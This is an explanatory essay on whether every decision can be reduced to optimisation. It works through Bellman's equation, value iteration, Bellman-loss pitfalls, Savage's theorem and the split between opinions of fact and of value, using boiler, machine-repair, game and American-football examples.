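# Can every decision be reduced to optimisation? Bellman's equation, unlimited computation and the place of opinion

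## What does it mean to say that every decision is an optimisation problem?

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Most of the mathematicians, economists, statisticians and philosophers who work on it describe a choice in the same way: the actions open to someone, the results each action might have, the probability of each result, and a number for how good that result would be. Choosing well then means finding the action with the best score, which is an optimisation problem. The reduction claim is the much stronger idea that, given unlimited computation, facts plus optimisation settle every decision and leave nothing to opinion. Facts would supply the probabilities, a computer would search for the best action, and a decision would have an answer in the way that a sum has one.

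### A worn boiler

Each autumn, a household with a worn boiler can replace it for £2,000 or keep it for another winter. Suppose a worn boiler has a 30 per cent chance of failing in any winter, and a failure costs £3,000, made up of £2,000 for a new boiler and the £1,000 the household would pay to avoid a spell without heat. To simplify the sums, suppose also, unrealistically, that a new boiler never gives trouble.

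Over a single winter, keeping the boiler costs 0.3 × £3,000 = £900 on average, and replacing it costs £2,000. If costs are counted as negative, these averages are expected utilities. An expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the numbers that the decider gives to the outcomes. By this measure, the household should keep the boiler. But a boiler that survives the winter is still worn the following autumn, so the calculation omits the costs of later winters, which make up most of the total.

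In decision theory, a state is a description of the situation that contains everything relevant to what happens next; here the states are "worn" and "new". A reward is a number that measures how good one step is, and a cost is a negative reward. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies rewards once for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.95, £1,000 next autumn counts as £950 now. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, such as "replace a worn boiler at once" or "keep it until it fails". A policy's value function gives the expected sum of discounted rewards from each state onwards.

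Under "replace at once", the value of the worn state is −£2,000. Under "keep it until it fails", the first winter costs £900 on average. The old boiler has a 70 per cent chance of still running the next autumn, and discounting multiplies the next winter's cost by 0.95, so each further winter adds 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 times as much as the one before. The total is £900 ÷ (1 − 0.665), or about £2,690. Replacing at once is therefore better by nearly £700, contrary to the one-winter answer.

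A problem of this form is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (the chances of moving from one state to another under each action) and rewards, and what happens next depends only on the current state and action. This last condition is easy to break by leaving relevant history out of the state. If a boiler that has failed twice is more likely to fail again, describing it only as "worn" is not enough, and the household has to add the repair record to the state.

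The Bellman equation, named after the American mathematician Richard Bellman, is the condition that a state's value equals the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted expected value of the next state. The policy of replacing the boiler at once meets this condition, because keeping it for one winter and then replacing it would cost £900 + 0.665 × £2,000 = £2,230, compared with £2,000 for replacing it now. Dynamic programming solves a many-step decision by working out the values of later states and using them to choose earlier actions.

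This result depends on the numbers used. Keeping the boiler would be the better policy if the yearly chance of failure were below about 9 per cent, or if the chance stayed at 30 per cent but the household would pay only £200 to avoid the cold. A plumber with records of many similar boilers could show the household that 30 per cent is too high. It is much harder to see what would show that £1,000 is too high, if that is how much these people dislike being cold. The chance of failure is therefore a matter of opinion of fact, a judgement about what is or will be the case, while the price of the cold is a matter of opinion of value, a judgement about what matters and how much. The discount factor is also partly a matter of value, since it can express plain impatience. If it were below about 0.79, keeping the boiler would again be the better policy.

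### The argument and its three premises

As an argument, the reduction claim runs like this:

1. Numbers, added up over time, can express whatever a decider wants.
2. Data fix the probability of each result of each action.
3. Unlimited computation finds the policy with the highest expected sum.

So nothing is left for opinion.

The argument has a gap even if all three premises are true. They establish that numbers can express a goal, but not which numbers are right. The household can enter £1,000 or £200 for the cold, and the computer will return a different policy in each case, but the premises give no reason to choose one figure over the other. The full conclusion requires a further premise that the values also come from facts, perhaps facts about the household that its past behaviour would reveal. Without that premise, the claim could hold for opinions about facts but not for opinions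 about values.

Each premise has had serious defenders. On goals, Douglas Hubbard, a consultant on measurement, argued in his 2010 book *How to Measure Anything* that calling something "intangible" is nearly always an excuse. The economist Robin Hanson quotes him at length in *Decision Theory Remains Neglected*. Hubbard reasons that if people care about something, they must be able to detect it in some way; if they can detect it, they can detect more or less of it; and anything that comes in amounts can be measured. These steps are sound, but optimisation also needs a rate of exchange between the things measured. A thermometer measures how cold the house gets, but not how to weigh a cold week against £1,000. Hubbard himself mentions surveys in which about a quarter of people refused to put a price on the environment, on the grounds that it has an absolute right to protection. He suspects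 a fear of numbers, but these people may instead hold a value that does not take the form of a price.

The economist John Rust, who has spent much of his career on dynamic programming, is more doubtful about putting goals and situations into mathematical form at all. In *Has dynamic programming improved decision making?* (2018), he argues that so few people and firms use the method largely because real decisions, such as choosing a career or a spouse, are fuzzy and hard to model. More computing power doesn't help when nobody has managed to formulate the problem mathematically.

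*Sequential Decision-Making Under Stochastic Uncertainty*, by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, says that finding the best strategy is very hard both computationally and statistically. Unlimited computation removes only the computational difficulty, since the household would still have seen just one boiler. Shalizi also notes that some people distinguish risk, which a probability distribution can represent, from uncertainty, where there is no basis for assessing frequencies. The premise about data is most plausible for risk.

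Hubbard's experience gives the premise some support. His roughly 80 major analyses contained over 7,000 variables, and by his calculation only a little over 180 needed further measurement before the client could decide. The existing uncertainty about the rest was tolerable. But Hubbard also relied on people's estimates, after training them until their stated odds matched how often they were right. Such estimates are much better than hunches, but they are still opinions of fact.

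Assuming unlimited computing power sets aside a large body of work on bounded rationality, which means choosing well with limited time, information and computing power. The economist Herbert Simon proposed it in the 1950s as a more realistic account of how firms decide. As Rust reports, Simon thought a limited decider could find either the best solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory one for a more realistic world. The reduction claim grants the decider unlimited computing power, so objecting that nobody could do the calculation doesn't refute it. An opponent has to challenge the goals or the probabilities, or show that no computer, however powerful, could compute some of the best policies.

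### From Leibniz to Bellman

The hope of settling disagreements by calculation is much older than the mathematics. In the late seventeenth century, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a symbolic language so exact that errors of reasoning would show up as errors of arithmetic. Two philosophers who disagreed could then sit down and say "let us calculate" instead of arguing. Leibniz never built the language, and he never worked out how to put a number on what somebody wants.

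*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, gives conditions under which a person's choices maximise expected utility. The person ranks gambles with known probabilities, and the rankings must be consistent in a few ways. For instance, the person can compare any two gambles and never ranks them in a circle. If the conditions hold, each outcome can be assigned a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The second edition (1947) added the proof. The utilities come from the person's own preferences, and the zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. One person's utilities therefore can't be compared directly with another's, which matters when a decision affects more than one person.

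Abraham Wald carried the approach into statistics. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), the statistician picks a rule for turning data into actions and suffers a loss when the action fits the facts badly. Usually no single rule is best whatever the facts are. Wald showed that, under fairly broad conditions, the rules worth considering are those that are best for some prior (the probabilities someone holds before seeing the data), or that come arbitrarily close to being so. He did not require the statistician to believe in a prior, and he also studied rules that guard against the worst case instead. Either way, the statistician has to supply a prior or some other criterion before the data can determine an action.

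Bellman contributed to the study of decisions made in sequence. He coined the term "dynamic programming" in 1950 while working at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with close ties to the Air Force. He later said he chose the name to hide the fact that he was doing mathematics there. Rust's list of the earliest applications includes Pierre Massé's 1944 work on hydroelectric reservoirs, Wald's 1947 work on sequential statistical decisions, and a 1951 study of inventories by Arrow, Harris and Marschak. In each case, someone else had already settled what counted as a good result, and the remaining task was to work out how to achieve it.

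### Savage's theorem and where the numbers come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed the probabilities were known. Leonard Savage, an American statistician, dropped that assumption in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and the resulting theory is the closest thing classical decision theory has to a foundation.

Savage began with only a person's choices between acts, where an act has a consequence for each way the world might turn out. He then set conditions on those choices. Under the best known, the sure-thing principle, if two acts have the same consequences whenever some event happens, those shared consequences should not affect which act the person prefers. Savage proved that a person who meets this and several other conditions behaves as if they had a single set of probabilities and a scale of utilities, and always picked the act with the highest expected utility.

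We can infer the household's probabilities from its choices, roughly as follows. Suppose it can choose between two bets. One pays £100 if its boiler fails this winter, and the other pays £100 if someone draws a red ball from a bag of 100, of which 30 are red. If the household prefers the bet on the boiler, it thinks the chance of a failure is above 30 per cent. If we then add red balls until it no longer cares which bet it gets, the share of red balls is the probability it gives to a boiler failure. We can infer its utilities in much the same way, from its choices among gambles for other prizes.

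The household therefore supplies both the probability of failure and the price of the cold. A neighbour with an identical boiler and the same repair records may put the chance of failure at 5 per cent and the price of the cold at £50, keep the boiler for years, and still satisfy each of Savage's conditions. The theorem rules out certain kinds of inconsistency and derives a decision from each person's opinions, but it does not show that either household is mistaken. This is a problem for anyone who bases the reduction claim on classical theory, because that theory takes opinions as inputs. A defender has to add that evidence would eventually bring the two households to the same probability, and also account for the different prices they put on the cold.

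People who apply the theory to personal decisions work in just this way. *Decision theory as an aid to private choice* (2012) describes a patient who had to decide whether to have a hip operation and used his own case in teaching. The analysis starts from what is already in the decider's mind, which the article calls untidy, complex, unstructured and unstable. By the end of the course, the patient and most of the students favoured surgery, and the surgeon admitted to underplaying some considerations and agreed. The patient also made the right decision to follow advice to avoid jolting the new hip, but he failed to act on it. Two months later he took a high-impact aerobics class and dislodged the hip, and he still limped twenty years on.

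Savage's conditions have critics too. In his notes on *Decision Theory*, Shalizi observes that people do not seem to conform very well to any of the theoretical ideals. He takes this as a reason to doubt that the theories capture rationality, while others conclude that people are irrational.

### The ideal policy, and a weaker claim

An ambitious modern version of the idea is meant to remove the personal element from the probabilities. Solomonoff induction, named after the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff, makes predictions from one universal prior over everything a computer program could generate, with more weight on shorter programs. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) combines this prior with the maximisation of expected future reward and offers the combination as a formal solution to the problem of acting in an unknown world.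 The solution is formal in the sense that the mathematics specifies the answer uniquely, although no computer can work it out.

Jameson Quinn conceded in a comment under Ngo (2021), *Excerpt from Arbital Solomonoff induction dialogue*, that with infinite computing power, Solomonoff induction followed by expected utility maximisation would be the ideal policy, and no rational process could lead to a better one. But Quinn warned that this ideal is a poor guide to what anyone should run on a finite machine, however large.

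Richard Ngo, who posted the excerpt, had objected to this use of ideals in an earlier essay, *Against strong bayesianism*. He asks the reader to imagine Blockhead, a machine consisting of an enormous table that lists the best action for every sequence of inputs up to a million years long. Blockhead would always act correctly without thinking, so studying it would reveal very little about thinking. This is a fair objection to treating the infinite case as a model of good reasoning. It is a weaker objection to the claim that every decision reduces to optimisation, because a defender of that claim can reply that a table of correct answers is exactly what they said was possible. The problem for the defender is that the actions in Ngo's table are optimal according to a given utility function, which somebody had to supply. Hutter's agent likewise gets its rewards from outside.

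Hanson holds a weaker view that avoids the difficulty. In *Join We Meta Adaptionists*, he says that in standard decision theory all decisions combine opinions on values with beliefs about facts. He then divides his own politics in the same way. His main value is that his culture should survive and adapt, which he presents as a priority that others may or may not share. On facts, he would rather argue about which institutions are best at gathering information than about the facts themselves. His proposal for government also separates values from facts. In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, Hanson (2013) summarises it as voters saying what they want and speculators saying how to get it.

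In *Beware Value Talk* Hanson adds that facts usually matter far more than values. He asks readers to review their last ten decisions and expects them to find that they knew roughly what they wanted but lacked information. That seems right for boilers and most purchases. One commenter replied that "what we want" changes its meaning in politics, where the wants are largely other people's and nobody can discover them by trying things out to see how they feel. This is a good objection, because Hanson's test covers decisions that a person makes alone and often, while opinions about value matter mostly in other kinds of decisions.

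A different objection is that the two kinds of opinion, probabilities and values, are hard to separate in practice. *Human decision processes are not well factored*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, says that people's first instinct is often to deny evidence that threatens their values, or to examine it more harshly than they would welcome news. A household that dreads the expense of a new boiler may find the plumber's 30 per cent hard to believe. If people do react this way, asking for their probabilities and values separately will not always separate them, because some of what they report as fact will be preference.

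## How does Bellman's equation turn a decision into a calculation?

The household's boiler problem was easy to solve because replacing the boiler ended it. With most equipment the problem recurs, because a repaired machine wears out again. The value of a worn machine therefore depends on the value of a sound one, which in turn depends on what happens once it wears. Bellman's equation lets us handle this circularity by treating the values of all the states as unknowns and solving for them together.

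Suppose a workshop owns one machine, which is either sound or worn at the start of each period. Running a sound machine earns 10 and leaves it worn next period with probability 0.5. Running a worn machine earns 4 and leaves it worn. The workshop can instead repair a worn machine, which costs 5, earns nothing that period and makes the machine sound for the next one. The discount factor is 0.9, and the workshop expects to operate indefinitely.

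The only real choice is whether to repair a worn machine. A repair costs 9 in total, 5 for the work and 4 in lost earnings. In return, the workshop gets a machine that earns 6 more per period and stays sound for two periods on average. Discounting reduces that gain, and the workshop faces the same choice when the machine wears out again, so it is hard to tell by inspection which option is better.

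### The principle of optimality

Bellman started from what he called the principle of optimality. If a plan is the best one available today, then the rest of the plan must be the best one available from whatever state the first action leads to. Otherwise the workshop could keep the same first reward, switch to a better continuation and end up with a larger total.

This argument relies on two features of a Markov decision process. First, the total is a sum, so improving the later part of a plan cannot make the earlier part worse. Second, only the present state matters, so the best way to continue from a worn machine is the same no matter how it became worn.

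Write V(s) for the value of state s under the best policy. If the workshop takes action a, it receives a reward r(s, a) and finds itself in some next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). By the principle of optimality, the best it can do from there is V(s′), which counts today as γV(s′), where γ is the discount factor. The action is therefore worth

r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. The best policy begins with whichever action makes this largest, so

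V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

This is the Bellman equation, and there is one for every state. It replaces an endless sequence of choices with a comparison between the actions available now. The machine has two equations:

V(sound) = 10 + 0.9 × [0.5 V(sound) + 0.5 V(worn)]

V(worn) = the larger of 4 + 0.9 V(worn) and −5 + 0.9 V(sound)

With only two unknowns, we can solve these equations by hand. Suppose repairing a worn machine is better than running it. Then V(worn) = −5 + 0.9 V(sound), and substituting this into the first equation gives about 53.45 for a sound machine and 43.10 for a worn one. Running the worn machine for one more period and then repairing it would be worth 4 + 0.9 × 43.10 = 42.79, which is less than 43.10, so repairing is better. The opposite supposition, that the workshop should always run a worn machine, leads to a contradiction because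 the values would be 50.91 and 40, but a repair would then be worth 40.82.

Repairing is only slightly better than not repairing. It costs 9 now and brings a sound machine instead of a worn one next period. With a discount factor of 0.9, it pays only if a sound machine is worth over 10 more than a worn one. At the solution the difference is about 10.3, so a somewhat lower discount factor would reverse the choice.

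### Value iteration

Testing each policy in turn soon becomes impractical. With two actions in each of 50 states there are already more than a million billion policies. Value iteration avoids listing them. It starts from any guess at the values, puts the guess into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and takes the results as the next guess. One pass through all the states is a sweep. Starting from zero, the machine's values develop like this:

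| Sweep | Sound | Worn, if run | Worn, if repaired | Worn (the larger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | −5 | 4 |
| 2 | 16.30 | 7.60 | 4.00 | 7.60 |
| 3 | 20.76 | 10.84 | 9.67 | 10.84 |
| 4 | 24.22 | 13.76 | 13.68 | 13.76 |
| 5 | 27.09 | 16.38 | 16.80 | 16.80 |
| Solution | 53.45 | 42.79 | 43.10 | 43.10 |

When the first guess is zero, the first sweep gives the best total for a workshop that will close after one period, the second for one that will close after two, and so on. With one period left, repairing a machine is worse than running it. Repairing is still very slightly worse with four periods left, but it is better with five or more.

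The sweeps settle down because each one brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses differ by at most D in every state. An action's score is its reward, which is the same under both guesses, plus 0.9 times an average of next-state values. Those averages can differ by at most D, so the scores can differ by at most 0.9D. Picking the best score in each state cannot widen the gap, because the largest of several numbers never changes by more than the biggest change among them. After one sweep, the two guesses therefore differ by at most 0.9D in every state.

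If one of the two guesses is the true values, a sweep leaves it unchanged, because the true values satisfy the Bellman equation. Each sweep therefore reduces the largest error in the other guess to at most 0.9 times what it was. If that guess starts at zero, its largest error is 53.45, and 82 sweeps are enough to bring it below 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.99, the error could shrink by as little as 1 per cent a sweep, so more patient deciders need more computation.

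Policy iteration, the main alternative, calculates the exact values of one policy, switches to any action that looks better given those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Starting from "always run", it finds the right policy for the machine after one switch.

The workshop can make a good choice before its estimates are accurate. By the fifth sweep it is already choosing to repair, although its estimates are only about half the true values. The choice depends on the difference in value between a sound and a worn machine, which settles long before the values do.

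### How wrong is a guess?

In most problems nobody knows the true values, so nobody can directly measure how far a guess is from them. But anyone who knows the rewards and probabilities can calculate the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation under that guess. The Bellman loss is the average of the squared differences over the states. At the zero guess, the left-hand sides are both 0 and the right-hand sides are 10 and 4, so the loss is (10² + 4²) ÷ 2 = 58. After one sweep the guess is (10, 4) and the right-hand sides are 16.3 and 7.6. The differences are now 6.3 and 3.6, so the loss has fallen to about 26.3.

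The violations also limit how wrong the values can be. Let the largest violation in any state be ε, and let D be the largest distance between the guess and the true values. A sweep moves the guess by at most ε, and it leaves the guess within 0.9D of the truth. So D can be at most ε + 0.9D, which rearranges to

D ≤ ε ÷ (1 − 0.9).

The value error is at most the largest violation divided by one minus the discount factor. For the zero guess, this limit is 100 and the true error is 53.45. After five sweeps, the largest violation is 2.66, so the limit is 26.6, and the true error is 26.4.

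If the loss, the average squared violation, is zero and every state counts in the average, then the violation is zero in each state. In that case ε is zero, so by the bound D is also zero and the guess equals the optimal values everywhere. The optimal values are therefore the only ones that satisfy all the equations. This uniqueness is the strongest support that the mathematics gives to the reduction claim. Two people who accept the same states, rewards, probabilities and discount factor must accept the same optimal values, and can differ only when choosing between tied actions.

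A small loss is much less informative than a zero loss. Here are three wrong guesses for the machine:

| Guess (sound, worn) | Largest value error | Bellman loss | Choice for a worn machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63.45, 53.10 | 10 | 1.0 | Repair |
| 54.45, 42.10 | 1 | 2.3 | Repair |
| 52.45, 44.10 | 1 | 0.6 | Run |

The guess that is 10 too high in both states has a lower loss than the guess that is off by 1 in each, because the equation compares the value of a state with the discounted values of the states that follow. If all these values are 10 too high, most of the error cancels, leaving a violation of 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. The guess with the lowest loss of the three is the only one that leads to the wrong action. It slightly undervalues the sound machine and slightly overvalues the worn one, and the workshop's decision depends on the difference between those two values.

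*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) analyses this problem for a fixed policy, where the equation uses the policy's own action in place of the best one. It proves that the average value error lies between the average size of the violation divided by 1 + γ and that size divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an average violation of 1, the value error could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. The paper also shows that both ends of the range can occur, so no proof could narrow it for every problem.

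When the model is known, this is only an inconvenience, and unlimited computation removes it entirely. A computer can keep updating its estimates of the values until the largest violation of Bellman's equation is below 0.001. At a discount factor of 0.9, the estimates are then within 0.01 of the true values.

### A repair that nobody tried

So far the workshop has known the chance that a sound machine wears out and what a repair achieves, but often a decision-maker has only records of what happened. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, distinguishes dynamic programming, which requires known rewards and transition probabilities, from reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning a policy from a sample of observed steps. Both aim to solve the Bellman equation. In Rawat's simulations, exact dynamic programming generally matched or beat learning from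 samples where it was possible to use it.

Suppose the workshop has kept perfect records for a century but has never repaired a machine. To compare actions, it now needs a value for each action in each state. The records cover only running a sound machine and running a worn one, so they give two equations. Running a worn machine must be worth 4 plus 0.9 times the value of a worn machine, and running a sound one must be worth 10 plus 0.9 times the average value of the state that follows. The records give no equation for repair, because the workshop has never done it.

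Suppose repairing is assigned a value of 100. A worn machine is then worth 100, since the workshop can choose the better action, and running it is worth 4 + 0.9 × 100 = 94. The sound machine is also worth 100. Both recorded equations hold, so the Bellman loss on the records is zero. But the true values are 43.10 for repairing, 42.79 for running a worn machine and 53.45 for running a sound one. The equation for repairing would reveal the mistake, because it gives −5 + 0.9 × 100 = 85 instead of 100, but the workshop has no data to check it against.

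Any other number for the repair would fit the records as well as 100, provided the other values follow from it. The workshop should repair if the number is above 40 and keep running the machine if it is below 40, so the records do not even determine which action to take. They would also look the same if a repair cost 6 instead of 5, and then the workshop should never repair.

The workshop could ask a mechanic for a quotation, which would help a great deal. But the quotation would be a new fact from outside the records, and the workshop would still have to believe that the repair works. More computing power cannot supply the quotation or that belief.

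Fujimoto and colleagues proved a general version of this result for a fixed policy. If the policy would ever lead from a recorded situation to a state and action missing from the data, some wrong set of values satisfies the Bellman equation on all the data. Rawat checked the result on a small engine-replacement problem with two levels of mileage and two actions. The data left out one of the four combinations, replacing an engine at high mileage. Rawat set the value of that combination 10 too high and solved the equations for the other three. Those equations held, apart from rounding, but the three values were wrong by 7.4 to 9.0.

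### Does this happen with ordinary methods?

The workshop's 100 is a deliberately bad choice, and a sensible learning method might never produce anything like it. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on five standard simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. For each robot they trained an expert policy and tried to estimate its values from a fixed set of a million recorded steps. In some data sets the expert policy had controlled the robot. In others a noisy version had controlled it, taking random actions between 10 and 50 per cent of the time and adding noise to the rest. The researchers could restart the simulated robot from any recorded position and add up the rewards that followed, so they could calculate the true values almost exactly.

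They compared two main ways of training a neural network on the records. One directly minimised the Bellman loss, while the other, fitted Q-evaluation, works more like value iteration. It uses a slowly changing copy of the network to estimate the value of the next step, and moves only the estimate for the current step towards the target. This matters because direct minimisation can also remove a violation by changing the value of the next step, even if that step is not in the records. This is how the workshop's 100 and 94 came to fit.

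On the humanoid with the expert's own data, direct minimisation had a Bellman loss of 1.11, and its values were off by 6 per cent of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had a loss of 45.58 and an error of 2 per cent. With the noisiest data, the loss from direct minimisation fell to 0.07 but its error rose to 63 per cent, while fitted Q-evaluation had a loss of 484 and an error of 10 per cent. Across all five robots and all five noise levels, the method with the higher Bellman loss had the more accurate values.

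Missing data could explain the results on noisy records, so the researchers also trained on single complete runs of 1,000 steps, which had no relevant gaps. They added a third method, which learned from the total rewards that followed each step. On the simulated cheetah, direct minimisation had about a seventh of this method's loss (the average size of the violations) but more than eight times its value error. The value errors were mostly in the same direction from one step to the next, so they cancelled in Bellman's equation, as they did in the guess that put both of the machine's values 10 too high. On two of the other robots, though, the third method did better on both measures. Even with complete data, then, a low loss sometimes accompanies bad values.

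This evidence has some limits. Fitted Q-evaluation diverged in several runs on the cheetah, and the researchers left those runs out of their averages, which makes the method look better than it was. The omission does not affect their main point, since direct minimisation still produced low losses and inaccurate values. When the expert policy had collected the data, the loss tracked value error fairly well across networks trained by direct minimisation, with correlations from 0.74 to 0.99. When the researchers measured the same networks on slightly noisy data, the correlations turned negative on all five robots.

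Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't solve the problem of missing data. It does well when the network's guesses about unrecorded actions happen to be good, and the researchers say that it relies on this. Rawat found that it didn't help in a textbook model of economic growth, in which a decision-maker chooses how much capital to keep for the next period. He generated 2,000 steps from the best policy, which soon settles into a narrow range, so the records covered only 11 of the 4,795 possible combinations of state and action. Direct minimisation reached a loss about 1,500 times lower than fitted Q-evaluation's, but the average value errors were almost the same, at 7.38 and 7.31. The policies derived from either set of values agreed with the best policy in fewer than one state in ten.

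Value iteration had already solved the same growth model on an ordinary computer, which is how Rawat knew the right answers. The two learning methods failed because they lacked the other 4,784 combinations, not because they lacked computing power.

### One next state is not enough

The simulated robots were deterministic, meaning each action had only one possible result. Fujimoto and colleagues chose them partly to avoid a separate fault that appears whenever chance affects what happens next.

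The Bellman equation compares a state's value with an average over the possible next states, but a single record shows only one of them. Squaring the violation in each record and then averaging gives a different answer from averaging first and then squaring. Jiang (2024), in *Rethinking the theoretical foundation of reinforcement learning*, shows that the loss calculated from single records equals the true Bellman loss plus the variance of the equation's right-hand side (the reward plus the discounted value of the next state).

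For a sound machine at the correct values, the right-hand side is 58.10 if the machine stays sound and 48.79 if it wears out. The average is 53.45, which equals the left-hand side, so the true violation is zero. But each record shows a gap of 4.66 in one direction or the other, and the average squared gap is about 21.7. More records make this figure more precise but no closer to zero.

The extra amount changes which guess has the lowest loss, because it is smaller when the guessed values of sound and worn machines are closer. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the two values together. Suppose the workshop has unlimited records of every action, including repairs, and gives sound and worn machines equal weight. The correct values then have a single-record loss of 10.8, but the lowest possible loss is about 5.2, at values of 61.84 and 57.17. Those values differ by less than 10, so the workshop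 would wrongly decide to keep running a worn machine. More data or a better optimiser would not correct this, because the workshop is minimising the wrong quantity.

The classic remedy is to draw two independent next states from the same state and action, which is why researchers call this the double-sampling problem. Multiplying the two violations together, instead of squaring one of them, gives the true squared violation on average. Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson note in *Bayesian Bellman Operators* that the usual gradient methods need two such samples to minimise the loss without bias. Someone with a simulator can return to the same state and draw again, but a workshop can't repeat a day that has passed.

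The workshop has an easier solution because it has only two states and sees each of them many times. It can group its records of sound machines, average what followed, and only then calculate the violation, which takes hardly any computation. In larger problems, a state may be a long list of measurements that never occurs twice, so there are no repeated records to average. Jiang mentions another remedy, which uses a second family of functions to estimate the average. It works only if that family can represent the average well enough, and the records alone may not show whether it can.

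### Where more computing power helps

Unlimited computation would, in a sense, provide unlimited data, since a computer could run a simulator for as long as anyone liked. Jiang describes the simulator as the key ingredient in the successes of reinforcement learning, because it offers unlimited data, decisions without real consequences and an easy way to test new strategies. But a simulator of the workshop needs a probability that a sound machine wears out, which somebody has to supply. If that number is wrong, running the simulator for longer will not correct it.

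With the machine's other numbers unchanged, repairing a worn machine is better only if the chance of a sound one wearing out is below five in nine, or about 56 per cent. The true chance is 50 per cent, so repairing is better. But if a workshop has records of only 20 periods with a sound machine, there is about a one in four chance that they show it wearing out 12 or more times. A workshop that took that frequency as the probability would keep running the worn machine, even if it solved the Bellman equation perfectly. More data of the same kind would reduce the risk of this mistake, to well under one in a thousand with 1,000 such periods.

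Noise also affects the step that picks the largest value. If the estimates for two actions are each right on average but contain random errors, the larger estimate will tend to be too high, because a positive error makes an estimate more likely to be the larger one. In Rawat's engine problem, the better action's value is 0.231 higher than the other's. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 raise the expected maximum by 0.18, nearly four-fifths of that difference. Since each sweep uses the results of the one before, such errors can build up. Reducing them takes more observations, not just more sweeps over the same ones.

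Fellows and colleagues give conditions under which enough data determine the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for a given policy. They begin with a prior over possible versions of the right-hand side and update it with observations. They prove that, as the data grow without limit, the prior's influence disappears and the estimate converges on the true right-hand side. The theorem assumes that the observations come from every part of the state space and that the model can represent the truth. If it cannot, the estimate converges on the closest approximation the model allows. For the workshop's question, a century of records without repairs does not meet the first condition. The workshop would have to repair a machine at least once or rely on someone who has.

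## Where has dynamic programming replaced judgement in practice?

In some board games, the rules determine which moves are available in each position and exactly what each move does, and both players agree on what counts as winning, so nobody has to estimate any of these. If the claim that decisions can be reduced to optimisation holds anywhere, it should hold here, and it does for small enough games.

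### Solving a game from the end

Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player facing one, two or three counters can take them all and win. A player facing four must lose, because every move leaves the opponent with one, two or three. A player facing five, six or seven can win by leaving four, and eight is another loss. Working upwards like this gives the result for a pile of any size, and a winning move wherever one exists.

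Chess programmers use the same method to build endgame tablebases, which are complete tables of results for positions with few pieces. They start from every possible checkmate. A position is a win if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a position that the opponent wins. The computer applies these two rules until they add nothing new, and the remaining positions are draws. This is dynamic programming with two opposing players, one choosing the move with the highest value and the other the move with the lowest. Since 2012, such tables have covered all endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings, a total of more than 400 trillion positions. If a grandmaster disagrees with the table about one of these endings, the table is right. Some of the forced wins are over 500 moves long.

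Checkers, or English draughts, has about 500 billion billion positions. In 2007, 18 years after starting the project, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They had worked backwards through all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forwards from the opening until the lines of play reached those positions. They could ignore most other positions because proving that a player can avoid losing requires only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves.

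Chess as a whole is far too large for this. Rust puts the number of positions at about 4.5 × 10⁴⁶ for chess and 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ for Go. The AI company DeepMind built programs that estimate the values of positions by playing against themselves, and these programs play better than any human. Nobody has proved that their moves are the best, but only a lack of computing power prevents a proof, since the rules contain all the relevant facts.

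### A coach's choice on fourth down

Sport also has clear rules and an agreed way of winning, but the results of players' actions are uncertain. In American football, a team has four attempts, called downs, to gain ten yards, and if it succeeds it gets a new first down. On fourth down the coach has three options. The team can punt, kicking the ball far down the field to the opponent. It can try a field goal, worth three points. Or it can "go for it" and try to gain the remaining yards, but if it fails, the opponent takes over where the play ended. A touchdown, scored by getting the ball over the opponent's goal line, is usually worth seven points.

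The economist David Romer, in *Do Firms Maximize?* (2005), used dynamic programming to check whether coaches in the National Football League (NFL) were making this choice well. He had called an earlier version *It's Fourth Down and What Does the Bellman Equation Say?* He divided the game into 101 situations, consisting of a first down at each yard line and two kinds of kickoff. The value of a situation is the number of points by which the team with the ball can expect to outscore its opponent from then on, if the two teams are equally good. These values satisfy

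V(i) = the average of [ P + B × V(j) ],

where P is the net points scored before the next situation, j is that next situation, and B is +1 if the same team still has the ball and −1 if the other team has it. The equation has no discount factor. The totals stay finite because, after several changes of possession, either team is about equally likely to have the ball, so their later gains cancel.

Romer estimated the values from the first quarters of 732 games between 1998 and 2000, which contained 11,112 situations. Value iteration can produce his estimates, with averages from the records in place of known probabilities. Some yard lines had few records, so he required the values to change smoothly along the field. Without that restriction, the estimates often implied that a team became worse off as it approached its opponent's goal.

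A first down on a team's own 1-yard line was worth −1.6 points. The value reached zero at about its own 15-yard line and then rose by a point for roughly every 18 yards. A team that has just scored must kick off, which is worth −0.6 points to it on average, so a field goal is worth a net 2.4 points and a touchdown 6.4.

Suppose a team is two yards from its opponent's goal line on fourth down. A field goal is almost certain to succeed, while an attempt at a touchdown has about a three in seven chance, so both bring in an average of three points immediately. But if the attempt fails, the opponent starts from its own 2-yard line, which is worth about 1.5 points to the team that failed. Going for the touchdown is worth about 3/7 × 6.4 + 4/7 × 1.5 = 3.6 points, compared with 2.4 for the kick, and would be the better choice even if its chance of success were only 18 per cent. Teams in Romer's sample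 faced this choice nine times and kicked every time.

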